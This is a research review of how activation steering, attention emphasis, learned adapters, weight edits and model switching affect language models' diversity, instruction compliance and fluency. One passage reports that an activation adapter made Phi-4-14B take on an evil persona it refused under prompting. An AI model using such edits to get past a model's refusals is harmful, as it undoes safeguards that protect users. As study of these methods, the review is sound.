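The experiments in *Want Better Synthetic Data?* also produced training data for classifiers, but the texts were product-style reviews and encyclopedia-style sentences in 11 languages, including Amharic, Sundanese and German. The four models that wrote them were Gemma 2 with 9 and 27 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion.

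One set of vectors targeted the language. For Slovak, for example, the researchers averaged the model's activations on Slovak text and subtracted the average for the other ten languages. For the other set, which targeted quality, they passed human-written text through a translation program, from Slovak to English to Chinese and back, and subtracted the activations on the translated text from those on the original. They scaled both sets of vectors to length 1 and added them at one layer at a time, early, middle or late in the model.

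A typical prompt asked for a positive review in a given language, and the model answered it 50 times. For topics, it wrote 20 sentences per prompt. The researchers discarded exact duplicates and measured the embedding distance among texts with the same label. When the prompt contains no examples, this distance is close to the usual meaning of response diversity because it compares repeated replies to one request. The researchers also measured lexical diversity as the share of three-character sequences in the whole data set that were distinct.

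Without examples in the prompt, most combinations of model, vector and layer increased diversity on both measures. Early layers worked best, and Gemma 2 27B was the main exception. With five human-written examples in the prompt, the gains were smaller and less consistent. Embedding distance still rose in 16 of 24 combinations, but fell in all six for Gemma 2 27B and by 45% in one for Llama 3.1 8B.

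Some of the added variety came from worse text. In the prompts with examples, the early-layer language vector raised embedding distance by 57% for Llama 3.1 8B and 44% for Llama 3.1 70B, two of the largest gains in the study. A judge model rated how well each text matched the requested label, a form of request compliance, and these ratings fell by 9% and 8%. For the 70B model, lexical diversity also fell by 30%, so its texts differed more in meaning but reused more of the same character sequences. Quality vectors at early layers usually caused smaller losses. For Gemma 2 9B, one such vector raised embedding distance by 23% and lowered the label rating by 3%.

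Steering still improved the classifiers trained on the generated data. When prompts contained no examples, quality vectors at early layers helped in 43 of 44 combinations of model and language. That count used the strength that worked best on validation data for each combination, and it fell to 35 with one strength per model. Variety can't be the whole reason for the improvement, because for Gemma 2 27B with examples in the prompt, early-layer quality vectors improved the classifiers by about two points on average while embedding distance fell slightly.

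### Why the two studies disagree

The designs differ in almost every respect.

| | Deshpande and colleagues | *Want Better Synthetic Data?* |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Four unwanted traits | A language, or human-like writing |
| Layers | All at once | One at a time |
| Strengths | 0.1 to 1.0 | 25 to 100 (Gemma), 1 to 4 (Llama) |
| Comparison | Stronger with weaker steering | Steering with no steering |
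| Replies | 1 to each of 100 prompts | 20 or 50 to each prompt |
| Measures of variety | Compression, phrases, vocabulary | Character sequences, embeddings |

The difference in what the studies compare could be enough to produce both results. Suppose a model's diversity is 100 without steering, and 130, 120, 110 and 105 at four increasing strengths. Steering raises diversity by 16% on average, but diversity and strength have a correlation of −0.99 across the four strengths. Guidance can produce a curve of this shape, with entropy rising slightly before it falls. We can't confirm this shape for steering vectors from the published figures, because the correlations leave out the unsteered model and the low-resource study averages its diversity results over all strengths.

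The choice of prompts matters too. If steering makes a model less sensitive to the prompt, variety across 100 prompts can fall while variety among repeated replies rises, as in the example with answers A to G. An unsteered model that has to write 50 positive reviews from one short instruction probably also repeats itself, so steering has more room to add variety there than in answers to 100 different questions. The low-resource study offers some support for this, since with the same models and kinds of vector, the gains were less consistent when examples were added to the prompt. However, the study suggests a different reason, that the examples already constrain what the model writes.

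The studies' results may differ because their vectors target different traits. A vector for sycophancy pushes towards one way of answering, while a vector for human-like writing may push away from stock phrases. This explanation is plausible, but no model received both kinds of vector. In the earlier study, the target made some difference on the 7B model, where steering towards sycophancy raised set-level variety and steering towards the other traits lowered it. On the 32B model, steering towards sycophancy lowered it too, so the target alone doesn't determine whether variety rises or falls.

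The effects of layer choice and steering strength are hard to separate. With the same normalised vector for unfaithfulness, Deshpande and colleagues got their best result at λ = 0.7 when steering every layer and at λ = 9 when steering one. The strengths in the two studies are therefore not directly comparable, and the earlier study may have steered its models more strongly overall. In the low-resource study, steering early layers gave larger gains than steering later ones for prompts without examples, but no runs steered every layer.

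Differences in how the two studies measured diversity probably explain less of their disagreement. Measures can diverge sharply, as they did for Llama 3.1 70B, but the low-resource study usually found gains in both wording and meaning. Failed replies are a more serious possible explanation, because garbled or off-topic reviews can raise both of that study's measures, and neither study measured diversity among compliant replies.

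The existing data from the low-resource study can isolate the effects of examples in the prompt and of layer depth, but no existing data can separate the effect of the steering target from the effects of the baseline and of how each team sampled replies. A single experiment could separate them by steering one model with a trait vector, a quality vector and a random vector, all of equal length. It would sample many replies to each of many prompts at every strength from zero upwards, and count only the replies that do what the prompt asks.

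## Experiments on instruction following under steering

The experiments that measured diversity under steering checked only loosely whether replies did what the user asked. Other experiments measure compliance closely, often with programs that check explicit constraints, but rarely measure diversity. Many of them steer the model towards the user's own instruction, so greater target adherence should also improve request compliance, but it does so only within a limited range of steering strengths.

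### Emphasising an instruction, and overdoing it

In 2024, Stolfo and colleagues built steering vectors for instructions by running a model on inputs with and without each instruction and taking the difference in activations. According to *DIAL*, the method moves each activation along the vector until its value along that vector reaches the average for inputs that contain the instruction. If that average is 5 and the current value is 2, the edit adds 3. The strength λ is therefore computed from the data, so the operator does not have to choose it.

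Other methods act on the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token matters for the next one. In selected parts of the model, PASTA (2023) reduces the weight on everything except the instruction. SpotLight (2025) holds the instruction's share of the weight at a target level. Both can cause over-steering, in which the model follows the instruction at the expense of the task.

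*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* measured this with school mathematics problems that the model had to answer in JSON, and scored the format and the answer separately. The table gives both scores for Llama-3.1-8B, the share of IFEval prompts it passed, and its average over seven scores, which include tests on long documents.

| Method | JSON format | Correct answers | IFEval | Average |
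|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 79.2% | 82.7% | 73.5% | 70.0% |
| Prompt with asterisks around the instructions | 83.1% | 82.9% | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Prompt with worked examples | 98.9% | 87.1% | 74.8% | 71.2% |
| PASTA, recommended strength | 99.2% | 48.1% | 66.7% | 62.3% |
| PASTA, tuned | 98.9% | 62.7% | 76.5% | 71.0% |
| SpotLight, recommended strength | 98.8% | 38.0% | 59.7% | 59.4% |
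| SpotLight, tuned | 95.4% | 78.7% | 76.3% | 72.1% |
| DIRECTER | 99.1% | 86.9% | 78.8% | 76.5% |

At its recommended strength, SpotLight made the format almost perfect and raised target adherence by 20 percentage points, but the model solved fewer than half as many problems as it did without steering. A user who needs the answer is therefore worse off.

### Steering only where it is plausible

DIRECTER, the method in the last row, checks every token before it lets the steering take effect.

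1. Run the model normally and note the probability of its most likely next token.
2. Run it again with steering, which multiplies the stored attention keys of the instruction's tokens by 100, and note which token is now the most likely.
3. Accept the steered prediction if the unsteered model gave that token at least half the probability of its own favourite.
4. Otherwise, steer only half as many layers and try again. If no steered prediction passes, use the unsteered one.

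Suppose the unsteered model's most likely next token is "The", with a probability of 0.5. If steering makes "Here" the most likely token, DIRECTER accepts the steered prediction if the unsteered model gave "Here" a probability of at least 0.25, half that of "The". When the unsteered model's second most likely token has less than half the probability of its most likely one, no other token could pass this test, so DIRECTER skips the steering to save time.

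Checking every token worked better than any constant setting. When the researchers steered a fixed number of layers throughout, one or two helped slightly, but more than that sharply reduced IFEval accuracy. Adding the plausibility check to PASTA and SpotLight also recovered much of what they had lost at their recommended strengths.

DIRECTER's average score is 6.5 percentage points higher than the ordinary prompt's and 5.1 higher than that of the best prompting method, but a prompt with worked examples did just as well on the mathematics problems. On IFEval, DIRECTER raised the average of prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy by 4.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, but by only 0.3 to 3.2 points for four other models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

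Part of the gain may not come from emphasising the instruction. Scaling randomly chosen tokens in the prompt raised accuracy from 77.5% to 79.2%, compared with 81.8% for the full method. Some of the random tokens presumably belonged to the instruction, which could explain the rise, but the researchers did not separate the effect of scaling those tokens from the effect of scaling the others.

The check preserved performance on the rest of the request. A judge model rated whether each IFEval reply completed its task, regardless of the formatting rules. The completion rate rose from 84.8% with the ordinary prompt to 91.7% with DIRECTER, and writing quality stayed the same, but DIRECTER generated about 16% fewer tokens per second.

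These results cannot show how steering affected response diversity because the main experiments used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. Ten runs on one prompt would give ten identical replies. With ordinary sampling, the plausibility check could greatly affect diversity. DIRECTER intervenes only where the unsteered model has at least two serious candidates for the next token, which is where repeated samples tend to diverge. Steering there could reduce diversity by making the model choose the same candidate every time, or increase it by making the candidates more equally likely.

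### Learning degrees of adherence

DIRECTER adjusts its steering strength automatically, but an operator may want to set it directly. Stating the strength in the prompt has little effect. When *DIAL* asked Gemma-2-9B to express a concept "at adherence level x/2" and varied x from 0.5 to 2, the concept score rose by only 0.15 or 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 2, depending on the judge. Classifier-free guidance gives much finer control through α, but it runs the model twice for every token.

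*DIAL* trains a small network, called an adapter, to reproduce the effect of guidance in a single run. The language model stays unchanged. Training repeats four steps.

1. Choose a request, an instruction and a value of α between 0.5 and 2.
2. Give the model the request and the adapter the instruction and α. The steered model writes a reply.
3. At each token of that reply, run the unsteered model with and without the instruction, and calculate the guided probabilities for the chosen α.
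4. Adjust the adapter so that the steered model's probabilities move closer to the guided ones.

Training doesn't require anyone to write or judge example replies, so the researchers could use 98,625 different instructions. One adapter handles any instruction given as text, including instructions it wasn't trained on.

The adapter edits activations at one layer. For each token it predicts a direction u and a threshold τ, which depends on α. With h for the current activation, the edit is

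h′ = h + max(0, τ − u·h) × u

followed by a partial rescaling towards the original length. If the activation already lies far enough in the chosen direction, the edit is zero. Like DIRECTER, the adapter therefore leaves some tokens alone. It edited between 12% and 67% of tokens at α = 0.5 and between 77% and 99% at α = 2. A variant that edited every token expressed concepts less well.

The saving in computation is large when a server handles many requests at once. The table shows how many tokens per second Gemma-2-9B produced on one H200 processor. The FLAS method also steers from a text description, but it calculates each edit in several steps.

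| Method | 1 request at a time | 256 requests at a time |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 149 | 12,863 |
| Adapter | 148 | 12,464 |
| FLAS | 126 | 11,008 |
| Guidance | 128 | 5,239 |

Across the batch sizes tested, the adapter kept 96% to 99% of the unsteered model's speed, while guidance kept 41% to 86%. Users wait slightly longer for the first token because the adapter also edits the prompt.

### More strength is not always more compliance

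The IFEval results show the effect of strengthening an instruction that is already in the model's prompt. Each figure is the percentage of the 541 prompts that the model passed.

| Model | Prompt only | Adapter only, α = 2 | Both, α = 0.5 | Both, α = 1 | Both, α = 1.5 | Both, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8 | 53.8 | 77.1 | 76.9 | 77.1 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3 | 49.9 | 71.9 | 71.9 | 70.6 | 70.1 |
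| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.6 | 47.5 | 78.0 | 75.6 | 73.8 | 71.2 |
| Phi-4-14B | 61.7 | 43.3 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 68.2 | 67.5 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 83.4 | 57.1 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 83.7 | 81.3 |
| Ministral-8B | 53.4 | 40.9 | 58.0 | 65.1 | 67.5 | 66.4 |

The models complied far less often with steering alone than with prompting, so the adapter supplements the written instruction rather than replacing it. Adding the adapter to the prompt improved compliance at some strength for five of the six models, all except Qwen2.5-7B, and the best strength differed between them. Llama-3.1-8B did best at α = 0.5. By α = 2 its compliance had fallen by 6.8 percentage points, or about 37 prompts, and was lower than with the prompt alone. Phi-4-14B and Ministral-8B, which had the most room to improve, peaked at α = 1.5.

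Small differences in the table could be due to chance. *DIAL* gives 95% intervals for the change at α = 1, and these exclude zero only for Gemma, Phi and Ministral. Many individual results also changed in ways the averages don't show. With the adapter at α = 1, Llama passed 58 prompts it had failed before and failed 47 it had passed. The figures for Qwen were 45 and 47. A user could therefore find that the model no longer follows a constraint it followed before, even where the average improved.

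One reason for the decline at α = 2 is that the prompt already supplies the instruction at its normal strength. Adding the adapter at strength α is roughly equivalent to guidance at 1 + α, so α = 2 corresponds to guidance at about 3, and guidance itself loses coherence beyond 2. For some models, its IFEval score also peaked and then fell. On Llama, it rose from 74.7% at α = 1 to 77.1% at 1.5, then fell to 75.4% at 2. Over-steering therefore doesn't come only from the adapter's imperfect imitation of guidance.

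Compliance also depends on the type of instruction. The table shows how often Gemma-2-9B complied with different types, with the prompt alone and with the adapter added.

| Constraint | Instructions | Prompt only | With adapter, α = 0.5 | With adapter, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter case | 89 | 71.9% | 77.5% | 88.8% |
| Length | 131 | 62.6% | 67.2% | 78.6% |
| Punctuation | 66 | 90.9% | 97.0% | 98.5% |
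| Language of the reply | 31 | 93.5% | 93.5% | 83.9% |
| Copying text | 41 | 65.9% | 70.7% | 58.5% |
| Word at a set position | 38 | 89.5% | 86.8% | 50.0% |

Gemma's total accuracy barely changed between α = 0.5 and α = 2, because gains on some constraints cancelled losses on others. Steering acts on the whole reply, which helps with global constraints such as a rule about capital letters that applies to every word. With local constraints, which concern a single position, it can put the word in the wrong place. For Llama, stronger steering reduced accuracy on both kinds of constraint.

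The IFEval figures probably overstate how well the adapter would handle an unusual constraint, because its training data included every type of instruction in the test. On a second benchmark, with types of instruction not in that data, adding the adapter at α = 1 slightly raised the scores of four models and lowered those of two. LFM2.5-1.2B satisfied 41.7% of the instructions with the adapter, down from 46.0% with the prompt alone.

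### Steering towards something the user did not ask for

In *AxBench*, the steering target is a concept unrelated to the user's request. The table gives overall scores out of 2, which *DIAL* takes from both published results and new runs.

| Method | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and adapter, α = 1 | 1.198 | 0.931 |
| HyperSteer (a network that writes a vector from a description) | 1.091 | 0.742 |
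| Adapter only, α = 2 | 1.059 | 0.702 |
| Prompt only | 1.049 | 0.700 |
| FLAS | 0.997 | 0.887 |
| RePS (a vector trained on preferences) | 0.892 | 0.606 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.641 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.322 | 0.178 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.191 | 0.151 |

The simplest vectors did much worse than prompting, even though the researchers used other requests to choose the best strength for each concept. The adapter used a single strength for every concept and roughly matched prompting on both models. Combining the adapter with prompting gave the best score on both.

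Separate ratings for Gemma-2-9B help show which part of the reply suffered, which an overall score does not. Each rating is the median of three judges' scores on 100 concepts kept out of training. For FLAS, the steering strength is the time T for which it applies the learned edit.

| Setting | Concept | Request | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter, α = 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.98 | 1.63 |
| Adapter, α = 1 | 0.93 | 1.97 | 1.47 |
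| Adapter, α = 2 | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.26 |
| Guidance, α = 2 | 1.58 | 1.90 | 1.28 |
| FLAS, T = 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.93 | 1.45 |
| FLAS, T = 2 | 1.26 | 1.88 | 1.29 |
| Prompt and adapter, α = 2 | 1.69 | 1.92 | 1.35 |

As α increased from 0.5 to 2, the adapter's concept score rose sevenfold, while its request score fell by only 4% and its fluency score by 23%. The request score for FLAS did not collapse either, although most of its concept gains came before T = 1. At a similar concept score of about 1.05, the adapter had a slightly higher request score than FLAS (1.96 against 1.88) and a higher fluency score (1.46 against 1.33).

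The measured loss on requests is small partly because the *AxBench* request rating does not account for broken constraints such as word limits. When GPT-4o-mini was the only judge, the adapter's request score fell about twice as much, by 8% over the same range.

Steering towards personality traits reduces coherence more. *DIAL* steered six models towards seven traits, such as humour and apathy. On Ministral-8B, the adapter at α = 2 expressed the traits about as strongly as a prompt did, scoring 86.7 out of 100 against 86.9. But its coherence score was 44.7, compared with 78.2 for the prompt.

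### Base models and aligned models

Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They used four models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and steered each towards 60 concepts, including carrots, doctors and the colour red. For every concept, the models wrote 1,000 replies to short requests such as "Tell a story".

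They tried three forms of activation steering: contrastive activation addition, inference-time intervention, and Linear AcT. Inference-time intervention takes its direction from a classifier that separates text with the concept from text without it. Linear AcT learns a transformation that makes the activations for one kind of text resemble those for the other. For comparison, they prompted the models and fine-tuned them on 400 sentences about each concept.

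When steering succeeded in introducing the concept into base models' replies, it made the replies much less fluent and less relevant to the request. The model often repeated itself. Steered towards carrots, SmolLM3-3B wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" again and again. Macocco and colleagues note that a study of steered summaries, *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2026), also found repetition. Contrastive activation addition gave the best compromise of the three steering methods, but prompting and fine-tuning produced replies that were more fluent and more relevant to the concept.

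The same steering methods hardly worked on aligned models. The replies were fluent and followed the request, but they rarely mentioned the concept and were mostly indistinguishable from unsteered ones. Larger Qwen3 models were also harder to steer than smaller ones.

Despite this result, activation edits can still steer post-trained models. *DIAL* steered six models, all instruction-tuned, and its adapter increased Gemma's concept score from 0.14 without steering to 1.42. Phi-4-14B refused to adopt an evil persona when prompted, scoring 0, but scored 24.4 out of 100 with the adapter alone. The edits that seem to fail on aligned models are simple ones derived from example sentences, which is consistent with the low *AxBench* scores for differences between average activations. The adapter instead learns to reproduce how the same model behaves when it is given the instruction.

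Steering strength may also explain part of the difference. An edit too weak to move an aligned model might work at a higher setting, and Macocco and colleagues recommend searching over settings for two of their three methods. They also found weaker resistance when they steered models away from toxic language. Aligned models usually became at least slightly less toxic, and activation steering beat both prompting and fine-tuning at this task.

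If an aligned model resists a steering vector and its replies do not change, their diversity cannot fall. A finding of no loss in diversity is therefore informative only if steering also increased the replies' adherence to the target.

Automatic ratings may also understate how much steering reduces instruction following. When Macocco and colleagues scored about 1,200 replies themselves, they agreed fairly well with their judge model on the concept and on fluency, but less well on instruction following. In 176 cases, they rated the reply as weakly connected to the request while the judge model rated it as strongly connected. Many of these replies explained the request instead of carrying it out. For example, a model asked to "Explain a belief" defined the word "belief".

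### What the diversity measurements show

Of the three main studies, Macocco and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on diversity. They calculated the average embedding similarity of the replies for each concept. Across 48 combinations of model and steering or prompting method, those that expressed the concept more strongly also produced more similar replies.

Some of this is unavoidable, because replies about carrots share a topic. In an example from the paper, a statement about carrots' vitamin content and the question "What is the sound of the carrot?", which share little besides the topic, have a similarity of 0.43. The statement and a sentence about London's population score only 0.10. Much of the rise could therefore come from the topic. The researchers also attribute part of the correlation to replies that only repeated the concept's name, which are similar to each other and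 useless to the user.

The replies answered a random mix of 100 requests, so the diversity measure covers variety across prompts. Diversity and request compliance tended to rise and fall together, since replies to different requests, such as a story and a description of the weather, should differ. Target adherence traded off against both. This pattern might not hold for ten replies to the same request, because following the request gives them something in common.

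The ratio of different words to total words within a reply was a good indicator of fluency, with a correlation of 0.81. Perplexity, a standard check on steered text that measures how poorly another model predicts it, had zero correlation with fluency. For example, a loop about carrots is highly predictable, so it gets a good perplexity score. The sampling settings may have made loops more common, because the software drew only from the most likely tokens that together held 60% of the probability.

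The theory of guidance gives reason to expect the adapter to reduce diversity somewhat, since training moves the model towards guided probabilities. *DIAL* cites earlier work in which learning from guidance reduced a music generator's diversity, and the researchers added a separate reward to counteract the loss. The adapter's compliance, fluency and persona scores are averages over single replies, so they do not measure whether repeated replies became more alike. The persona test would be convenient for checking this, because it drew four or ten replies to each question from the same model at the same strength.

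Any such comparison would need to filter out broken text. With the adapter at α = 1 and no written instruction, 41.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's persona replies degenerated into text with few ordinary connecting words, compared with 5.2% under prompting. This probably happened because training covered only the most probable tokens and left the rest poorly controlled.

Limiting Llama to its 64 most likely tokens eliminated the problem, so the researchers used that setting for every method on this model. But the limit can also exclude unusual words that make good replies differ, so a fair test of diversity must apply it to the unsteered model too.

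## Experiments that steer towards variety

The steering experiments described so far targeted a trait or an instruction, and any change in variety was a side effect. Other methods target variety itself. They change the activations of replies written in parallel, the model's weights, which of two models chooses each word, or only the prompt. Most of them make replies more varied, so they differ mainly in how much they reduce quality and compliance.

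### Pushing parallel replies apart

An ordinary steering vector is the same for every sample, which tends to make the samples' activations more alike. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* introduced STARS in January 2026, a method that gives each sample its own vector. The model writes N replies to one prompt in parallel. At every token, the software collects the N activations at one layer, calculates N vectors that move those activations apart, and adds one to each reply's activation.

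Let the columns of a table H be the activations, and the columns of V the steering vectors. The objective is

maximise log det((H + V)ᵀ(H + V)), subject to VᵀV = λ²I

The determinant is the squared volume of the box whose edges are the steered activations. This volume is zero if two edges point the same way, and it grows as they spread out. The constraint gives every steering vector length λ and makes them all perpendicular, so no two replies are steered in the same direction.

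Suppose two replies both have the activations (1, 0, 0), so their cosine similarity is 1 and the parallelogram they span has an area of 0. Adding (0, 1, 0) to one and (0, 0, 1) to the other gives (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and span an area of 1.7. If the added vectors are three times as long, the cosine similarity falls to 0.1.

Solving the problem fully takes many small steps, which is too slow to repeat at every token. STARS instead starts with random vectors that are perpendicular to each other and to all the activations, then adjusts them once using a formula. This came within about 2% of the full solution in about 3% of the time.

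The software also rescales λ at every token, and steering is strongest when the replies are most alike. At the stronger of the paper's two main settings, with 20 replies and activations of equal length, each steering vector is about 3.2 times as long as an activation if the activations are identical and 0.7 times as long if they are perpendicular to one another.

### What STARS gained on tests and ideas

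In the main experiment, the researchers asked two small models to write 20 test cases for each of a set of programs. They measured line coverage, the share of a program's lines that at least one working test runs. Tests that crash add nothing to line coverage, so it roughly measures diversity among compliant replies. They compared STARS with two simpler edits of the same strength. One added random vectors, and the other pushed each reply away from the group's average. The table gives results at temperature 1.

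| Method | Gemma-1.1-2B: tests that run | Gemma-1.1-2B: line coverage | Qwen3-1.7B: tests that run | Qwen3-1.7B: line coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.0% | 5.4% | 11.9% | 60.0% |
| Random vectors | 1.1% | 6.5% | 15.7% | 71.7% |
| Away from the average | 1.1% | 4.5% | 58.1% | 74.3% |
| STARS | 3.8% | 34.8% | 41.9% | 91.1% |

STARS had by far the highest coverage, but part of the gain came from better tests rather than more varied ones. For Qwen, the share of tests with valid syntax rose from 18% to 72%. This share is an average over individual tests, so variety alone can't raise it. Steering must have fixed some other failure, perhaps in the output format.

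The results for Gemma at a temperature of 0.2 separate the two effects better. STARS raised the share of tests that ran from 1.4% to 4.4%, and coverage from 1.4% to 39%. Without steering, the model seems to have written nearly the same test 20 times for each program, so either almost all of them worked or none did. With STARS the attempts differed, and many more programs got at least one working test. A single test per program already gave 37.4% coverage, so further working tests covered few new lines.

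For Gemma, STARS reduced the share of tests with valid syntax from 90–96%, depending on the temperature, to about 80%. The results also depend on where the edit is made. STARS normally changes the outputs of the attention heads, the parts of a layer that combine information from earlier tokens. When the researchers applied the stronger setting after the layer's next stage instead, only about a quarter of the tests had valid syntax and coverage fell to almost zero. A weaker edit at that point worked well, with coverage of 33.5% and valid syntax in 87.7% of tests at temperature 1, so the edit's strength must be chosen more carefully there.

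In a second experiment, two 3-billion-parameter models each proposed four scientific ideas for each of 118 keywords. GPT-4.1-mini scored the ideas out of 10 for originality, feasibility, clarity and fluency, which is the benchmark's term for how different the four ideas are. At a temperature of 0.2, the stronger STARS setting raised Qwen2.5-3B's fluency from 2.68 to 5.09, but sampling the unsteered model at temperature 1 gave 5.42. At that temperature, STARS added only 0.39 for Qwen and 0.19 for Llama.

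The evidence on quality is mixed. In the paper's main results, the originality of Qwen's ideas at temperature 1 was 6.22 without steering and 6.30 with it. In a later comparison on the same benchmark, originality fell from 6.13 to 5.65, while feasibility rose from 5.55 to 5.92. The steered ideas differed more from each other, but it isn't clear that they were individually more original.

STARS added between 0.1 and 2 seconds per question. The operator needs access to the model's activations and has to generate all the replies together, so the method doesn't help someone who repeats a question in separate conversations a day apart.

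### Amplifying the weights for creative prompts

An edit to a model's weights affects every conversation. In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that matter for creative prompts but not for plain ones. The procedure needs no example replies and no training.

1. Write short creative prompts, such as "Surprise me", and plain ones, such as "Be precise".
2. Run the model on both sets and score every weight. The score is the size of the weight multiplied by the size of the input it acts on, summed over all tokens. A weight of 0.2 acting on an input of size 3 scores 0.6, so it outranks a weight of 0.5 acting on an input of size 1.
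3. In each layer, take the highest-scoring weights for the creative prompts, for example the top 10%, and remove any that are also in the top 10% for the plain prompts.
4. Multiply the remaining weights by 1 + λ.

The researchers tried many settings on six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and kept the settings that made each model score best on a test of naming ten nouns as different in meaning as possible. The edited models scored at the 94th percentile of human results on average, about the same as activation steering (93.9) and above creative example prompts (87.9).

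The word lists also became less repetitive. Before editing, a model's ten most common words made up 25.5% of its output on average, and all three model families often produced "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone". The edit cut that share by 10.2 percentage points and raised the entropy of the vocabulary by 0.59 nats, which is equivalent to using 1.8 times as many words equally often. Activation steering cut the share by 6.6 points.

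These scores don't reflect any loss of compliance. The researchers sampled until they had 120 valid lists at each setting, so a model that often broke the rules could still score well on its valid lists.

### More surprising, less useful

Schapiro and colleagues used two other tasks to test whether the edit generalises. The models suggested unusual uses for objects such as a brick or a paperclip, and invented challenges for a game show. The researchers recruited 720 people to rate the replies, 30 for each combination of six models, two tasks and two steering methods. Each person saw five replies from the original model and five from the steered one, without knowing which was which.

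The paper reports differences in standard deviations, where by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On the object task, the weight edit raised originality by 0.36 and surprise by 0.43. The originality gain was statistically significant for four of the six models, and the surprise gain for five. On the game-show task, originality rose by 0.40 and overall creativity by 0.24. The significance tests treat the raters as independent, but the raters all judged the same small pool of texts, 20 per condition, so the tests may understate how much the results depend on those particular texts.

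The suggested uses for objects became less useful. One edited model proposed hollowing out a book, gluing wood strips inside and playing it as a marimba. Raters found this idea very original but not very practical. Even among the unedited models' suggestions, more original ones tended to be less useful (correlation −0.49). The edited models may therefore have just moved along this existing trade-off. To test whether editing improved the trade-off, Schapiro and colleagues measured how much of the space of originality, surprise and usefulness the replies covered. The edited models' replies covered 15.2% more, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.18).

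Replies to these longer tasks became only slightly less alike. The table shows how much average embedding similarity fell relative to the unedited models.

| Method | Object uses, same model | Object uses, different models | Game-show tasks, same model | Game-show tasks, different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight edit | 2.4% | 3.3% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Activation steering | 6.6% | 4.7% | 3.0% | 2.5% |

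On the object task, activation steering reduced embedding similarity more than the weight edit did, but it did not reliably raise the human ratings. Lower embedding similarity therefore doesn't establish that people will find the replies more original. The comparison is not quite even, because the weight edit came from short prompts and the activation vector came from high- and low-scoring word lists. A direction that helps a model list unrelated nouns may have little to do with inventing a game. An activation vector from the short prompts did worse on the word test than one from the lists, and the researchers did not pursue it.

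The edit also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of factual knowledge, by an average of 3.13 percentage points, or about 16 questions in 500. Schapiro and colleagues tried to prevent this by not editing any weight that was important for exam questions. This halved the number of edited weights, but accuracy fell by another 0.71 points. They conclude that the same weights serve both abilities, though their importance scores may be too crude to separate them. They did not test explicit constraints such as word limits.

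### Switching between two models

BACo, which Wang and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026, runs a base model and its aligned version side by side and chooses between them while generating text. It does not change either model's activations or weights.

1. The aligned model writes the first token.
2. At the start of each new word, both models predict the next token. If the aligned model's favourite is punctuation or formatting, the aligned model writes it.
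3. Otherwise, the software looks at the base model's most likely token. If its probability is below a threshold γ, the base model draws the next token. If not, the aligned model does.
4. The reply can end only when the aligned model considers an ending the most likely next step.

The steps above match the paper's main text and published algorithm. An appendix describes the combination of steps 2 and 3 differently, and its version would send almost every word to the base model.

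The rule uses the base model's uncertainty as a sign that several continuations are reasonable. Suppose the next token begins the name of a place for a summer trip, and the base model's most likely token, "Grand", has a probability of 0.15. This is below γ = 0.3, so the base model samples the token, and repeated samples can name different places. If it samples "Grand", then "Canyon" might have a probability of 0.95, which is above γ, so the aligned model generates the next token. At γ = 0 the aligned model generates the whole response, and raising γ makes the base model generate more of the tokens.

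Wang and colleagues report a 21.3% joint improvement in diversity and quality over the strongest competing method. The next table shows coverage, the area under a method's curve of diversity against quality, for *NoveltyBench*, one of their three data sets. The table also helps identify the source of the improvement.

| Method | All diversity measures | Measures of meaning only |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, varying temperature | 0.142 | 0.142 |
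| Aligned model, varying temperature | 0.200 | 0.128 |
| Nudging (the aligned model adds some tokens to the base model's text) | 0.176 | 0.161 |
| Two aligned models, same switching rule | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Base and aligned models, random switching | 0.451 | 0.409 |
| BACo | 0.474 | 0.452 |

Switching at random between the base and aligned models achieved 95% of BACo's coverage, while switching by rule between two aligned models achieved almost none. Most of the benefit therefore comes from using the base model. The rule still matters for the best settings, since random switching added nothing to the frontier for semantic entropy, which measures how widely replies spread over distinct meanings.

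BACo's advantage was smaller elsewhere. For long stories, it still had the highest coverage, but it supplied 20% of the joint frontier, compared with 44% for the aligned model at various temperatures and 27% for the base model. With Olmo 2 models instead of Llama 3, Nudging had higher coverage than BACo (0.281 compared with 0.236), but BACo supplied far more of the frontier.

BACo also worked on the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, but a lot of repetition remained. At equal reward scores, 15% of its results fell below a similarity of 0.6, compared with 8% for the best ordinary sampling method.

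### People's judgments and checkable tasks

Four computer science students compared BACo with the aligned model on 20 prompts from *NoveltyBench* and 20 from real conversations, with three replies per method. They found BACo's replies more varied for 79% of the *NoveltyBench* prompts and 64% of the conversation prompts, and more creative for 80% and 62%. They also rated the quality of BACo's replies higher, by a wide margin on *NoveltyBench* and by 0.39 points out of 5 on the conversations.

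The gain in quality is surprising because one of BACo's two models writes poor replies. The design of the comparison may explain it. The researchers adjusted BACo and the aligned model until their reward scores were about equal, at just under 6 out of 10. The aligned model had scored 7.62 at its default settings in an earlier test on real conversations, so the raters probably saw it at a temperature high enough to damage its text. If so, the study supports the claim that BACo is a better way to increase variety than raising the temperature, but not that its replies are better than those of an aligned model at its default settings.

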